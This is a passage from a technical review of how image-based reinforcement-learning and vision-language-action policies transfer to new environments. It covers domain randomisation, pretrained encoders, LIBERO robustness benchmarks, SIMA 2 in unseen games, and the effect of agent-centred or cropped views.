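Randomised rendering alone does not guarantee success on a real robot. Petropoulakis and colleagues used it to train every image-based policy in their grasping experiment, yet success rates on the real arm ranged from 24 to 84 per cent. The experiment doesn't show how much randomisation contributed, because they trained none of these policies without it.

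Tests in an altered simulation also did not reliably predict performance on the real arm. The best image policy did slightly better on the real arm than in that simulation, while the worst did only about half as well.

More randomisation can also make a task too hard to learn. In Scheikl and colleagues' experiments, image policies failed to learn a threading task when the camera moved in every episode. An engineer may then need to use a better network or start with a narrower range of camera angles.

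### Does randomisation bring hand design back?

Randomising images requires someone to decide which visual details don't matter to the task, which weakens one argument for using images, that they spare the engineer this kind of decision. Random recolouring is harmless if the robot has to push a block, but it would ruin Jia and colleagues' task of sorting red and blue blocks into matching boxes. The program that alters the images cannot distinguish these cases unless someone specifies whether colour matters.

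The evidence supports much of this objection. Cobbe and colleagues expected the value of any particular alteration to vary between environments. In KAGE-Bench, random coloured patches helped with most, but not all, of the hardest changes. Park and colleagues argue that VIGOR's robustness doesn't depend on which strong alteration it uses, because it also transferred well on three tasks when they replaced the photographs with random filters or frequency masking. But in their more detailed results, the version with random filters did well when colours changed, while its performance dropped sharply on background videos. Random filters mainly change colours and textures, so they give little practice with the new shapes in a video.

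LSP partly automates the choice by taking the directions of its noise from the data. The engineer still has to set the strength, and a strong direction can carry information that the policy needs. In Heist, a standard nudge along the strongest direction changed the policy's action probabilities several times as much as in the other four games. The best noise strength tended to be lower in games where the policy was more sensitive, but five games are too few to establish a rule.

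The best reply to the objection is that these choices are much less specific than those behind a state vector. VIGOR used the same shifts, the same collection of photographs and the same half-and-half split for ten tasks, from balancing a pole to opening a door, whereas a state vector would have needed a different list of numbers for nearly every task. Engineers also don't have to measure the randomised properties, such as the wallpaper, after deployment.

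Randomisation takes less work than designing a state vector for every task, but it gives weaker protection. Randomising colours reliably protects a policy only from colours similar to those used in training, while an accurate state vector that leaves out colour protects it from any change of colour.

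## Do pretrained vision models and large multi-task policies transfer to new environments?

Researchers can pretrain a policy's image encoder on a large collection of photographs, which vary far more than the scenes of a typical simulator. They also pretrain larger models on text and on demonstrations of many tasks. Policies built in these ways mostly keep working when colours, lighting or backgrounds change, but they do much worse when the camera moves or objects change places. In unseen games, they complete some tasks and fail many others.

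### Borrowing an encoder from photographs

In *Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Xue and colleagues (2022) built the method PIE-G around a network trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They used features from an early layer because early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, while later layers are more specialised for naming what is in a photograph. They froze the network's weights and used reinforcement learning to train only the parts that turn features into actions.

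Yuan and colleagues froze the encoder except for the running mean and standard deviation it uses to normalize each feature, which they let update while the policy trained. They found that this helped the policy cope with new scenes.

The table averages their results over five simulated control tasks for colours and six for each kind of video. SVEA also uses reinforcement learning but trains its encoder from scratch.

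| Method | New colours | Easy background videos | Hard background videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | 287 | 329 | 76 |
| SVEA | 755 | 748 | 408 |
| PIE-G | 785 | 744 | 593 |

PIE-G builds on DrQ-v2, but pretraining on photographs explains only part of the large difference between them, because PIE-G also trained on strongly altered images. SVEA did too, so it is the fairer comparison. In that comparison, the pretrained encoder made almost no difference for new colours and easy videos, but it helped a great deal with hard videos, which change quickly and remove even the ground under the robot.

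Texture changes gave a similar result. A DrQ-v2 policy opened a drawer in every attempt in its training scene, but in only 5 per cent of attempts with a blanket texture. PIE-G's success rate fell from 97 to 85 per cent with the same change. But pretraining on photographs did not help PIE-G cope with a new viewpoint in Wibowo and colleagues' robot-hand tests.

Freezing an encoder stops it from adapting to the quirks of the training scenes, but the policy can still use a shortcut because the features still describe the background. If the frozen encoder discards something the task needs, such as the exact angle of a box, training the rest of the policy cannot recover it. Fine-tuning the encoder can recover it, but may also specialize the encoder to the scenes in the new data.

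### Which encoders transferred best?

In a much larger experiment, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, trained 240 encoders and 11,520 policies. The robot, a single finger with three joints, had to touch a cube or push it to a target. Each encoder learned to compress simulated images of the robot into ten numbers from which a second network could redraw the image. The researchers then froze the encoders and used reinforcement learning to train policies that received the ten numbers, the joint angles and speeds and, for pushing, the target position.

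Träuble and colleagues trained the encoders on cubes of eight colours but the policies on only four, so they could separate colours that were new only to the policy from colours that were also new to the encoder. When the encoder had been trained on the colour, policies that did well in training also tended to do well in the test. Encoders that reconstructed their training images more accurately also tended to produce better policies. Neither training performance nor reconstruction accuracy reliably predicted test performance when the colour was new to the encoder.

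In a test that worked better, the researchers trained a small network to read properties such as the cube's position from the ten numbers, then measured its errors on images with unfamiliar colours. Encoders that did well on this test tended to produce policies that also coped with unfamiliar colours. The test took about a thousandth of the computing needed to train one policy to reach the cube, but it required some images with known cube positions.

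Some encoders are *disentangled*, meaning that each number they output describes one property, such as the cube's colour or its position along one axis. Policies using these encoders transferred no better than policies using other encoders from which a small network could read the cube's properties equally well. Disentanglement was widely expected to help, because a policy could ignore the colour by ignoring one number. Adding noise to the images while the encoder trained did improve transfer.

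Many policies also worked on the real robot without randomised rendering or further training. The researchers picked 50 policies whose encoders had done well on the quick test, using real images, and had them reach for green and blue cubes. About 80 per cent brought the finger within 5 centimetres of the cube, a standard far easier to meet than the one in the grasping task of Petropoulakis and colleagues. The encoders had also trained on images of this setup, so the experiment provides little evidence about encoders trained on general photographs.

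### Policies that take instructions

Because a vision-language-action model also receives an instruction, one policy can perform many tasks. OpenVLA is a well-documented example. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, describe how it works:

1. Two pretrained vision networks turn the camera image into a series of feature lists.
2. A language model with 7 billion parameters receives these together with the instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate".
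3. The language model outputs one symbol for each number in the robot's command. Each symbol stands for one of 256 equal intervals that cover the usual range of that number.

If a displacement usually lies between −2 and 2 centimetres, each of the 256 intervals is about 0.16 millimetres wide. The symbols replace the 256 least-used entries in the model's vocabulary, so the model produces movements the same way it produces words. The vision and language parts first learn from internet data. The whole model then learns to imitate demonstrations from many robots, and usually a smaller set for the task at hand.

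Liu and colleagues cite models of this kind that clean unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms. A new home changes the furniture, objects, lighting and layout at once, so success there doesn't show which of these changes a policy can handle. Simulators allow more controlled tests.

### New lighting, new cameras

Many of these tests build on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 40 tabletop tasks and human demonstrations for imitation learning. The best models succeed in more than 95 per cent of its standard tests, which closely resemble the demonstrations. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) created 10,030 variants of the tasks. They moved the outside camera up to twice as far away or swung it around the scene, changed the robot's starting pose, and altered the lighting, background, objects, instruction wording and image noise.

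The table compares the success rates (%) of OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA that Fei and colleagues tested, with those of three models from 2026. ABot-M0 comes from *RoboSeed* (2026), MCF-Proto from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) and ΔWAM from the paper of the same name (2026).

| Model | Moved camera | New robot pose | New lighting | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56 | 32 | 89 | 93 |
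| OpenVLA-OFT, more varied demonstrations | 93 | 30 | 95 | 94 |
| ABot-M0 | 66 | 61 | 95 | 94 |
| MCF-Proto | 70 | 66 | 98 | 93 |
| ΔWAM | 61 | 96 | 87 | 94 |

New lighting and backgrounds cause few failures, while moved cameras remain difficult. The camera scores also overstate how well the policies cope, because most of the stronger models have a second camera on the robot's wrist, and LIBERO-Plus leaves that view unchanged. Without the wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded only 10 per cent of the time when the outside camera moved. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) therefore hides the wrist view in its tests.

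The second row shows the effect of adding 20,000 more varied demonstrations, which Fei and colleagues generated with the same program that produced the test scenes. Success with a moved camera rose to 93 per cent, from 56 per cent for a comparable model without the extra data, but success from new robot poses rose only from 22 to 30 per cent.

The benefit also disappeared on a different benchmark, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), which tested 17 policies on eight tasks with 42 other kinds of change. When the change was in place from the start, the version of OpenVLA-OFT with the extra demonstrations averaged 59.2 per cent, compared with 59.3 per cent for the comparable version without them. As with randomised images, the extra variety mostly protected the policy from changes like those it had trained on.

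No policy tested in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* was robust overall. The policies succeeded 64 to 99 per cent of the time in the standard scenes, but 34 to 71 per cent when changes were present from the start. The timing of a change could matter as much as its type. LingBot-VA, which had the highest success rate in the standard scenes, succeeded 6 per cent of the time when the camera started in a new position and 61 per cent when it moved during the task.

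### Familiar movements in unfamiliar layouts

A policy can also score high on LIBERO without being able to find the object. In six of the ten tasks in one group, the object to pick up never moves between tests, and in the other four it moves by at most 1.9 centimetres. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) moved it by 4 to 12 centimetres in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*. To make sure the new positions were reachable, they kept only those where a separate model succeeded at least 75 per cent of the time.

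At the new positions, X-VLA's success rate fell from 98 to 22 per cent, while that of π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, fell from 98 to 89 per cent. Transfer can also depend as much on how often a policy uses a new image as on what the image shows. Both models plan several movements from each image, and in this test they carried out ten before using a new image. By default, π0.5 carries out 50, which takes 2.5 seconds, and with that setting it succeeded only 40 per cent of the time at the new positions.

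Ide and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 200 scripted demonstrations of one task, all with the object in its usual places. The model still succeeded in every standard test, but its success rate at the new positions fell from 93 to 35 per cent. Fine-tuning on LIBERO's own human demonstrations caused an average loss of only about 7 points, so the damage depends heavily on the data and the training procedure.

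*LIBERO-PRO* (2025), another set of altered LIBERO tasks, concludes that scores above 90 per cent "largely reflect rote memorization". In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 in 381 runs where the instruction or the layout had changed, usually so that the robot had to do something new. In 69 per cent of the runs, the robot instead performed a familiar task or a mixture of familiar tasks. For example, when told to put a plate on a cabinet, it smoothly put a bowl there.

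The robot still used the camera image to guide its movements, rather than replaying recorded ones. When the researchers moved the target by 10 centimetres, the arm followed it. When they swapped two objects and also shifted them, the arm followed the wrong one, which now stood near the target's usual place. The image guided the arm accurately but did not determine which object it went for.

This happens because the demonstrations are consistent with more than one rule. If the soup tin is always on the left when the instruction mentions soup, a policy can learn either "find the soup tin" or "go to the object on the left". More demonstrations with the same layout cannot distinguish the two rules, as in the example with two numbers.

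Chen and colleagues tested this explanation on a real robot arm. They trained one policy by imitation on 400 demonstrations in a single layout, and another on 400 demonstrations across four layouts. With objects in new positions, the first succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts and the second in 30. A third policy used the same four layouts, but each training step paired demonstrations that had the same instruction but required different movements. It succeeded in 35 of 40 attempts.

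The images must show how layouts differ. In one simulated version, Chen and colleagues mirrored the scenes from front to back, which changed the correct movements but left the main objects in similar parts of the image. The policy then had to produce different actions for images it could hardly tell apart, and its success in ordinary scenes fell from 94 to 24 per cent.

### What reinforcement learning adds

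Reinforcement learning might make up for narrow demonstrations by exposing a policy to its own mistakes. Liu and colleagues tested this with OpenVLA on a simulated task, putting an object on a plate. They trained one version by imitation on 16,000 demonstrations from a motion-planning program, after finding that more did not help. They trained the other on 140 demonstrations and then with PPO, using a small reward for holding the correct object and a larger one for putting it in the right place. Both versions trained with 16 objects and 16 table designs. The table shows success rates in per cent.

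| Test | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78 | 94 |
| Unseen table design | 72 | 84 |
| Strong image disturbance | 51 | 67 |
| Unseen objects | 45 | 71 |
| Object and plate in new positions | 57 | 81 |
| New starting pose of the arm | 34 | 80 |
| Object moves during the task | 29 | 75 |

The reinforcement-learning policy scored higher than the imitation-learning policy throughout, but it was not clearly better at ignoring changes in appearance. On an unseen table, the imitation-learning policy's success fell by 8 per cent and the reinforcement-learning policy's fell by 10 per cent. This is unsurprising, because the policy saw no new tables during reinforcement learning.

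A policy trained by reinforcement learning encounters many more arm positions and failed grasps than one trained to imitate demonstrations. When the arm started in a new pose, the imitation policy's success rate fell by 57 per cent and the reinforcement-learning policy's by only 15 per cent, even though both had always started from one fixed pose in training. The imitation policy often carried on after missing the object, probably because the motion planner's demonstrations contained no misses. Human demonstrations might have included some, so the experiment may exaggerate the advantage of reinforcement learning. It also covers only one type of task, in simulation.

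Results on LIBERO are less encouraging. RIPT-VLA, which adds reinforcement learning to its training, scored 68 per cent on LIBERO-Plus, while OpenVLA-OFT scored 70. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, RIPT-VLA averaged 55 per cent and OpenVLA-OFT 59 when changes were in place from the start. The models may differ in other ways, but a likely reason RIPT-VLA did no better is that practice in nearly identical scenes adds little variety. Chen and colleagues also found that varied layouts kept much of their advantage when reinforcement learning followed imitation, which suggests that reinforcement learning is no substitute for varied layouts.

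### One policy for many games

Games provide the most direct test of one policy in many environments. SIMA 2, an agent from Google DeepMind, uses a single network for all its games, whereas DQN needed a separate one for each. It receives the screen as video along with a written instruction, and responds with key presses and mouse movements (SIMA Team, 2025, *SIMA 2*). It gets no state vector, which commercial games rarely provide.

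SIMA 2 started as Gemini Flash-Lite, a general model for images and text. It learned mostly by imitating recordings of people playing, then by reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check. It trained in ten environments, including *No Man's Sky* and *Goat Simulator 3*. In these environments, its success rate was about twice that of its predecessor, SIMA 1, and close to that of experienced players.

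The researchers then tested SIMA 2 without further training in *ASKA*, a Viking survival game, and on 50 kinds of task in *Minecraft*. In *Minecraft*, SIMA 2 succeeded at least once on 26 of the 50 kinds of task, while SIMA 1 did so on two. In both games, SIMA 2's overall success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's. SIMA 2 did transfer to new graphics, menus and rules, but it still failed often.

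The tasks were hard for people too. On a subset of them, players new to the games succeeded on their first attempts about 19 per cent of the time in *Minecraft* and 32 per cent in *ASKA*. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from comparing these players with the agent, because people more often ran out of time, while the agent more often explored badly.

SIMA 2 later improved in *ASKA* by practising there while another Gemini model scored its attempts. Its scores on a fixed set of tasks eventually passed the researchers' threshold for success. This was fine-tuning rather than zero-shot transfer, but it required no new human demonstrations, and neither the policy nor the reward needed a state vector.

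### Images, pretraining, instructions and actions

SIMA 2 combines images, pretraining, instructions and a shared set of actions, so its success cannot be credited to images alone. Images let one network receive the screen of any game, but SIMA 1 also received images and transferred far less. None of the tests on LIBERO replaced the images with a state vector of exact object positions. When Fei and colleagues replaced every camera image with a black frame, success fell almost to zero. This shows that the models depend on their cameras, but not that a state vector would have transferred worse.

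Pretraining matters, but few studies isolate its effect. Träuble and colleagues come closest for encoders, having trained policies in the same way on many of them. SIMA 2 differs from SIMA 1 in its pretrained language model, its training data and its use of reinforcement learning, so comparing them does not show how much pretraining contributed. Pretraining was not enough by itself. Without training on game actions, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded in 3 per cent of tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro in 7 per cent.

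How a policy uses its pretrained model can matter too. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) attributes a gap in robustness to how the pretrained model's output reaches the policy, not to the pretrained model itself. The paper's model ranked fourth of fourteen on LIBERO-Plus but succeeded only 10 per cent of the time when the camera was moved.

Instructions are easier to study separately because researchers can change the text without changing the scene. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction entirely, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of LIBERO tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, its success fell almost to zero. The layout in this group usually reveals the task, so the policy had little need to learn from the instructions. In another group, where ten tasks share one scene, Chen and colleagues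 found that changing the instruction often made π0.5 perform a different familiar task, so it responded to the words but did not reliably follow them.

Irrelevant text can also make a policy look worse at vision. Ide and colleagues confirmed that LIBERO-Plus adds technical settings, such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381", to 85 per cent of its instructions. Removing these settings raised the success rates of two versions of SmolVLA, a small model, by 18 to 52 points. The success rates of the other eight models changed by at most about 8 points. Some of the failures on LIBERO-Plus that appeared to come from cameras or lighting were therefore caused by the odd text.

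How a policy represents actions also affects transfer. Most robot policies express movements along fixed axes. The command to move 10 centimetres towards a block might be (10, 0) when the block is in front of the hand and (0, 10) when it is to the side. If one axis always points towards the block, the command is (10, 0) both times. MCF-Proto chooses its axes from what it observes. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* reports the largest gains with moved cameras and new robot poses, where fixed axes should cause the most trouble.

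Commanding relative movements is not enough, though. In Ide and colleagues' results, π0, an earlier version of π0.5 that also outputs displacements of the hand, succeeded only 13 per cent of the time with objects in new positions. X-VLA, which commands absolute positions, did better.

SIMA 2 uses a keyboard and mouse, so it has the same outputs in every game, which avoids the problem posed by DQN's varying set of joystick actions. But what each key or button does still changes between games. In *The Gunk*, an adventure game absent from its training, SIMA 2 had to use an unfamiliar suction tool. It inferred from the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen that it should hold down the left mouse button.

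## Does an agent-centred or cropped view transfer better than a view of the whole scene?

Researchers often replace a picture of the whole scene with a small window that follows the agent. This combines *re-centring*, which shifts the picture to keep the agent in the same place, with *cropping*, which removes whatever is far from the agent. Re-centring often helps a policy transfer even without cropping. Cropping helps in some tasks, especially on larger maps, but it can also lower performance.

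Cropping an image always removes information, but re-centring it on the agent need not. If the re-centred image is large enough to show a whole walled room from any position, the distances to the walls still give the agent's location, and shifting the image back recovers the original. Better transfer from re-centring alone is therefore not evidence that hiding global information helps.

### One rule for a whole wall

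*Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (Charniak, 2020) uses a 7 by 7 grid to argue for re-centring. The outer cells are walls, so the agent can move in the inner 25, and it earns a reward for reaching a star. If the cells are numbered row by row from 0, the cell in row r and column c is number 7r + c. When the agent stands in row 2, column 1, next to the left-hand wall, its marker is in cell 15. When it stands two rows further down, its marker is in cell 29.

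Charniak's network has essentially one layer of weights, which turns the contents of the cells into a score for each of four moves. Suppose the agent learns not to move left from cell 15. The walls are in the same cells at every step, so they can't help predict when moving left is a bad idea. The network has to rely on the agent's marker, so training lowers the weight that connects "agent in cell 15" to "move left". The weight for cell 29 stays the same, so the agent has to learn separately not to move left from there. Five cells border each of the four walls, so the agent has to learn 20 such cases.

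The re-centred grid has 11 by 11 cells, enough to show the whole room wherever the agent is. The agent is now always in cell 60, and the cell to its left is always cell 59. A single weight, from "wall in cell 59" to "move left", covers the entire left-hand wall, and four weights cover all the walls. Charniak then made the network share its weights between the four directions and between mirror images, so that what it learned about one wall applied to the others too.

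Charniak trained these policies by reinforcement learning on 1 to 16 combinations of starting cell and star position, then tested them with the star in cells where it had never been during training. The table shows how often they reached the star, averaged over 20 repetitions.

| Training combinations | Fixed view | Re-centred view | Re-centred view, shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28% | 90% | 100% |
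| 4 | 26% | 88% | 97% |
| 1 | 18% | 35% | 89% |

The re-centred policies did better even though their input had 121 cells instead of 49. Song and colleagues found that extra inputs widen the generalisation gap when the meaning of those inputs changes between levels, but re-centring made the meaning of the inputs more stable.

However, Charniak's network is unusually simple. Re-centring might be less useful for a convolutional network, which already detects a wall in the same way anywhere in the picture. But the later layers of a convolutional network usually have separate weights for each region, so it can still learn different rules for different places.

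### Four games and six views

Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020, *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*) tested convolutional networks trained with reinforcement learning on four simple games. Besides re-centring and cropping the picture, they tried rotating it so that the player's avatar always faced up, and converted the policy's moves so that "up" meant "forward".

- In *Simple Zelda*, the avatar fetches a key and takes it to a door in an open room. Both were always on the left in training and on the right in the tests.
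- *Zelda* adds inner walls and roaming enemies. The policies trained on five levels and faced 45 others.
- In *Boulderdash*, the avatar must collect ten diamonds and reach an exit while avoiding enemies and falling boulders.
- In *Solarfox*, a spaceship that never stops moving collects diamonds and must avoid bullets and the edges of the map.

For Boulderdash and Solarfox, the policies were trained on five levels and tested on 50 computer-generated ones. The table shows the percentage of test games won, averaged over three training runs. There are six views instead of eight because cropping around the avatar also re-centres the picture.

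| View | Simple Zelda | Zelda | Boulderdash | Solarfox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, whole map | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 49.0 |
| Rotated | 70.5 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Re-centred | 3.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 86.1 |
| Re-centred and rotated | 49.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 55.1 |
| Re-centred and cropped | 14.9 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 90.7 |
| Re-centred, cropped and rotated | 62.9 | 22.0 | 1.0 | 86.4 |

Solarfox gives the clearest support for re-centring. With or without it, the policies won about 87 per cent of their training games, but re-centring raised their test wins from 49.0 to 86.1 per cent. This makes sense in a game where the policy mainly has to judge the ship's distance from edges, bullets and diamonds. Cropping raised test wins further, to 90.7 per cent, but results varied enough between runs that this small gain could be due to chance.

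In Zelda, re-centring alone made almost no difference. Adding cropping to a re-centred and rotated view raised test wins from 0.9 to 22.0 per cent, so leaving out distant parts of the map seems to have helped. Ye and colleagues suggest that the area around the avatar is more likely than the whole map to resemble something from training. Even so, the best policies won 66 per cent of their training games, three times their rate on new levels.

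Boulderdash provides little evidence either way, because the policies won no more than 30 per cent of the training games with any view. The researchers suspect that the policies struggled because the screen doesn't show how many diamonds the avatar has collected.

Simple Zelda mainly tests rotation. Policies with a fixed view had learned to go left, which always failed in the tests. With rotation and a random starting direction, the key could appear on any side of the picture during training. But rotation made results much worse in Solarfox, where it also cut training wins to 29.5 per cent when used alone. One likely reason is that turning the whole map without re-centring it makes the ship jump to another part of the picture at every turn.

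All the re-centred views also needed the agent's position, which the policy never had to work out. Ye and colleagues took this position from the game engine, although they expected that simple image tracking could supply it instead. A camera mounted on the agent, such as one on a robot's wrist, does not need the position because it moves with the agent.

They also had to redraw the avatar as a plain square. In early tests on Simple Zelda, policies barely won any new levels, even with all three changes to the view. Cropping had removed nearly all the global information, but the avatar's drawing still turned along with the map, so a policy could identify left from the avatar's pixels and keep moving that way. The square improved test results in every experiment, while replacing the other objects with squares brought no clear further gain.

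### A centred view with nothing hidden

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, tested re-centring and cropping on a different kind of transfer, in which the room was familiar and only the combination of object and task was new. Their agent acted in a room of 9 by 9 cells and received written instructions such as "put the picture frame on the bed". It learned by reinforcement learning to find all ten objects, but practised putting only three of them on the bed. The test was to put the other seven there.

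With a fixed view of the room, the agent succeeded in 40 per cent of the tests. With a window of 5 by 5 cells centred on the agent, it succeeded in 60 per cent, although the training task was harder. But the window also hid most of the room, so the agent might have done better because it had to learn to remember what it could no longer see, and not because it was always in the middle of the picture.

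Hill and colleagues therefore trained another agent with a centred window about twice as wide as the room, which kept everything in view.

| | Whole room visible | Part of the room visible |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed view | 0.40 | not tested |
| Centred view | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Hill and colleagues conclude that the rise from 0.40 to 0.64 came from keeping the agent in a constant position in the picture. Missing information can't explain the rise, because both agents could see the whole room. Hiding part of the room from an agent with a centred view brought no further gain.

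The comparison isn't perfect, because the researchers had to draw each cell with 7 by 7 pixels instead of 9 by 9 to fit the larger window into memory. They also trained an agent with a fixed view at this lower resolution, but they don't report its score. In the fixed view, an object hid the agent while the agent carried it. The researchers ruled this out as an explanation by testing a version that kept the agent visible, which did not help and scored 0.38.

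Each average comes from only five training runs. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain from re-centring the whole room, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, is about 0.09 to 0.39. This is good evidence that re-centring helped in this task, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The same calculation for hiding part of the room gives an interval from a loss of 0.19 to a gain of 0.11. Cropping is therefore unlikely to account for most of the improvement, though it could still have some effect.

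### What cropping does on larger maps

Cropping, unlike re-centring, can make rooms of different sizes look the same. If we ignore the star, a window of 3 by 3 cells in Charniak's grid can show only nine patterns: open floor, a wall on one of four sides, or one of four corners. In a room with 30 by 30 open cells, the agent could stand in 900 places instead of 25, but the window would still show only those nine patterns. A re-centred picture of the whole room would show walls at distances that never occurred in training. However, the star is usually outside the small window.

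Earle, Jiang and Togelius (2024), in *Scaling, Control and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Level Generators*, isolated this effect using policies that designed mazes. A policy visited the cells of a map one at a time, chose what to put in each, and earned reward for making a long route from the player to a door. The view was always centred on the current cell, so only the size of the window varied. All the policies in the table were trained by reinforcement learning on maps of 16 by 16 cells, and the largest window showed a whole map of that size from any cell.

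| Window | Reward on 16 × 16 maps | Reward on 24 × 24 maps | Reward on 32 × 32 maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 22 | 45 | 59 |
| 16 × 16 | 48 | 40 | 20 |
| 24 × 24 | 42 | 19 | 0 |
| 31 × 31 | 51 | −10 | −15 |

At the training size, the policy with the smallest window earned less than half as much reward as the one with the largest. On the biggest maps, the smallest-window policy did much better than all the others. Earle and colleagues suspect that the policies with large windows used the border of the map to locate the agent, then built a memorised maze. On a larger map, the border isn't where it was in training. If they are right, re-centring the view still left the agent's absolute position available to the policy, and cropping helped by removing that information.

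The effect was smaller when the policies had to design dungeons with keys and enemies. On the biggest maps, policies with a window of 3 by 3 cells scored 548, and those with the largest window scored 492. In another dungeon experiment, policies with windows from 15 to 31 cells wide all scored between 474 and 498, with no clear trend by window size. These results don't support the researchers' statement that smaller windows "always increase generalization to new level sizes".

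More varied training can also remove the advantage of seeing the whole map. When the maze policies trained on maps of many shapes, those with the smallest window earned 20 on new maps of the same kind, and those with the largest earned 19.

### From two experiments to a general rule

Later researchers have treated the results of Ye and Hill as a general rule. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, cite both papers for the claim that "egocentric frames of reference promote generalization for reinforcement learning agents". On that basis, they chose an egocentric view for agents that collect coins in a small room, without comparing it with a fixed view. The agents' window reached only five cells in each direction, so it also cropped the scene in larger rooms. Human players got a fixed view, partly because pilot participants found the moving picture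 confusing.

*The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) gives its baseline agents both the full map of a complex dungeon game, 21 by 79 cells, and a crop of 9 by 9 cells around the character. The crop is included "for improved generalization" and proved important in preliminary experiments.

The evidence is too narrow to show that agent-centred or cropped views transfer better in general. Hill and colleagues tested new combinations of object and task in one small room, and Ye and colleagues found a large gain from re-centring alone in only one of four games.

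No direct replication of either experiment seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work uses lists of object positions instead of images. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) subtracted the position of the player's character from that of every object. As in the pushing task, these relative positions stay the same if the whole scene moves. Every object remains in the list, so this is re-centring without cropping. They trained policies by reinforcement learning on 13 Atari games and tested them on altered versions of ten. A transformer lost 30 per cent of its score with absolute positions and 4 per cent with relative ones. When the only change was to shift the game within its empty border, it lost 50 per cent and about 1 per cent respectively.

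A pixel policy lost 88 per cent of its score after the same shift. Derstroff and colleagues didn't test a re-centred image, so we can't tell from their experiment whether re-centring would have prevented the loss. On the altered games the pixel policy lost only 7 per cent, far less than pixel agents lost in the earlier Atari tests, though those tests used a different selection of games and a different measure.

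The choice of centre also matters. In a simulated game of tag, the agent had to catch a target among moving distractors. It made 22.4 catches per episode when positions were relative to itself, 20.7 when they were relative to the target, 1.4 with a fixed landmark as the centre and 0.7 with a distractor. With absolute positions it made 1.8. These scores come from the training environment, so they measure learning, not transfer. Shifting the whole scene doesn't change positions relative to a landmark or to the agent, so immunity to shifts was evidently not enough, and the centre also had to be something that mattered to the agent's next move.

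### Mixed and contrary results

Other comparisons are less favourable to agent-centred views. *CROP* (2023) reports that reinforcement-learning policies with cropped views were close to optimal on an unseen maze, but one policy with a full view did about as well. The experiment used only one test maze, so it is weak evidence for or against cropping.

*Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) includes results for DQN on four grid tasks. In a room with moving obstacles, DQN succeeded 91 per cent of the time with a window of 7 by 7 cells that followed the agent, and 5 per cent with the full grid. In a memory task, it succeeded 22 per cent of the time with that window, 49 per cent with a smaller one and 40 per cent with the full grid, and the results varied widely between runs. It nearly always failed the other two tasks with every view. The full grid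 differed from the windows in both its frame of reference and how much the agent could see. The policies weren't tested on new kinds of environment.

The best frame of reference can also depend on how the policy expresses its actions. In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019), agents learned more slowly and performed worse with a fixed view than with an agent-centred one. A simple rule such as "move forward when food is in front of you" seemed harder to discover when the view was fixed but the actions were relative to the agent. In *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022), simulated pedestrians, which received lists of numbers, usually learned best with positions relative to themselves. But when their goals could lie in any direction, they learned best with absolute positions and actions along fixed axes.

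*BeyondEgo* (2026) also found a large benefit from a view that the agent didn't carry with it. It tested humanoid robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which usually learn by imitation. In 200 altered scenes, the policy succeeded 23.5 per cent of the time with only the robot's own camera, and between 49.5 and 65 per cent with an outside camera added, depending on how it combined the two views. Success in familiar scenes also rose, from 48 per cent to between 74 and 92 per cent, so part of the improvement came from doing the task better everywhere. The robot kept its own camera throughout, so the result is evidence against leaving information out rather than against using an agent-centred view.

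## Do robot arms transfer better without a fixed camera or readings of their own position?

A camera on a robot's wrist gives an agent-centred, cropped view. Most arms that learn from images also receive a fixed camera's view and proprioception, or readings of the arm's own position. Both inputs contain global information, since the fixed camera shows where things are in the room and proprioception usually gives the hand's position relative to the robot's base.

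Removing the fixed camera or the arm's readings of its own position often helps the arm cope with a new table height or moved objects, sometimes by a lot. The remaining cameras must still show what the arm needs to see to do the task. The largest gains come from experiments whose demonstrations kept the table and objects within a narrow range of positions. Some researchers got better results by keeping the position readings and changing how the policy learned from them.

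### Wrist camera against fixed camera

Hsu, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Vision-Based Manipulators Need to Also See from Their Hands*, compared the two cameras on a simulated arm that had to pick up a particular cube. Each policy received one 84 by 84 view, the hand's position relative to the base, the gripper's width and a contact signal from each finger. After training, the researchers changed the scene in three ways:

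- They raised or lowered the table by 5 or 10 centimetres.
- They replaced the three distracting objects (one red, one green and one blue) with three of a single colour, which was sometimes new.
- They covered the table with 20 new textures, after training with five.

If the table, the cube and the hand all move down 10 centimetres, the wrist camera's picture of the cube stays the same, while the fixed camera's picture changes. A wrist camera both re-centres and crops the scene, so this comparison can't show which of the two matters, unlike Hill and colleagues' test, which used a centred view of the whole room.

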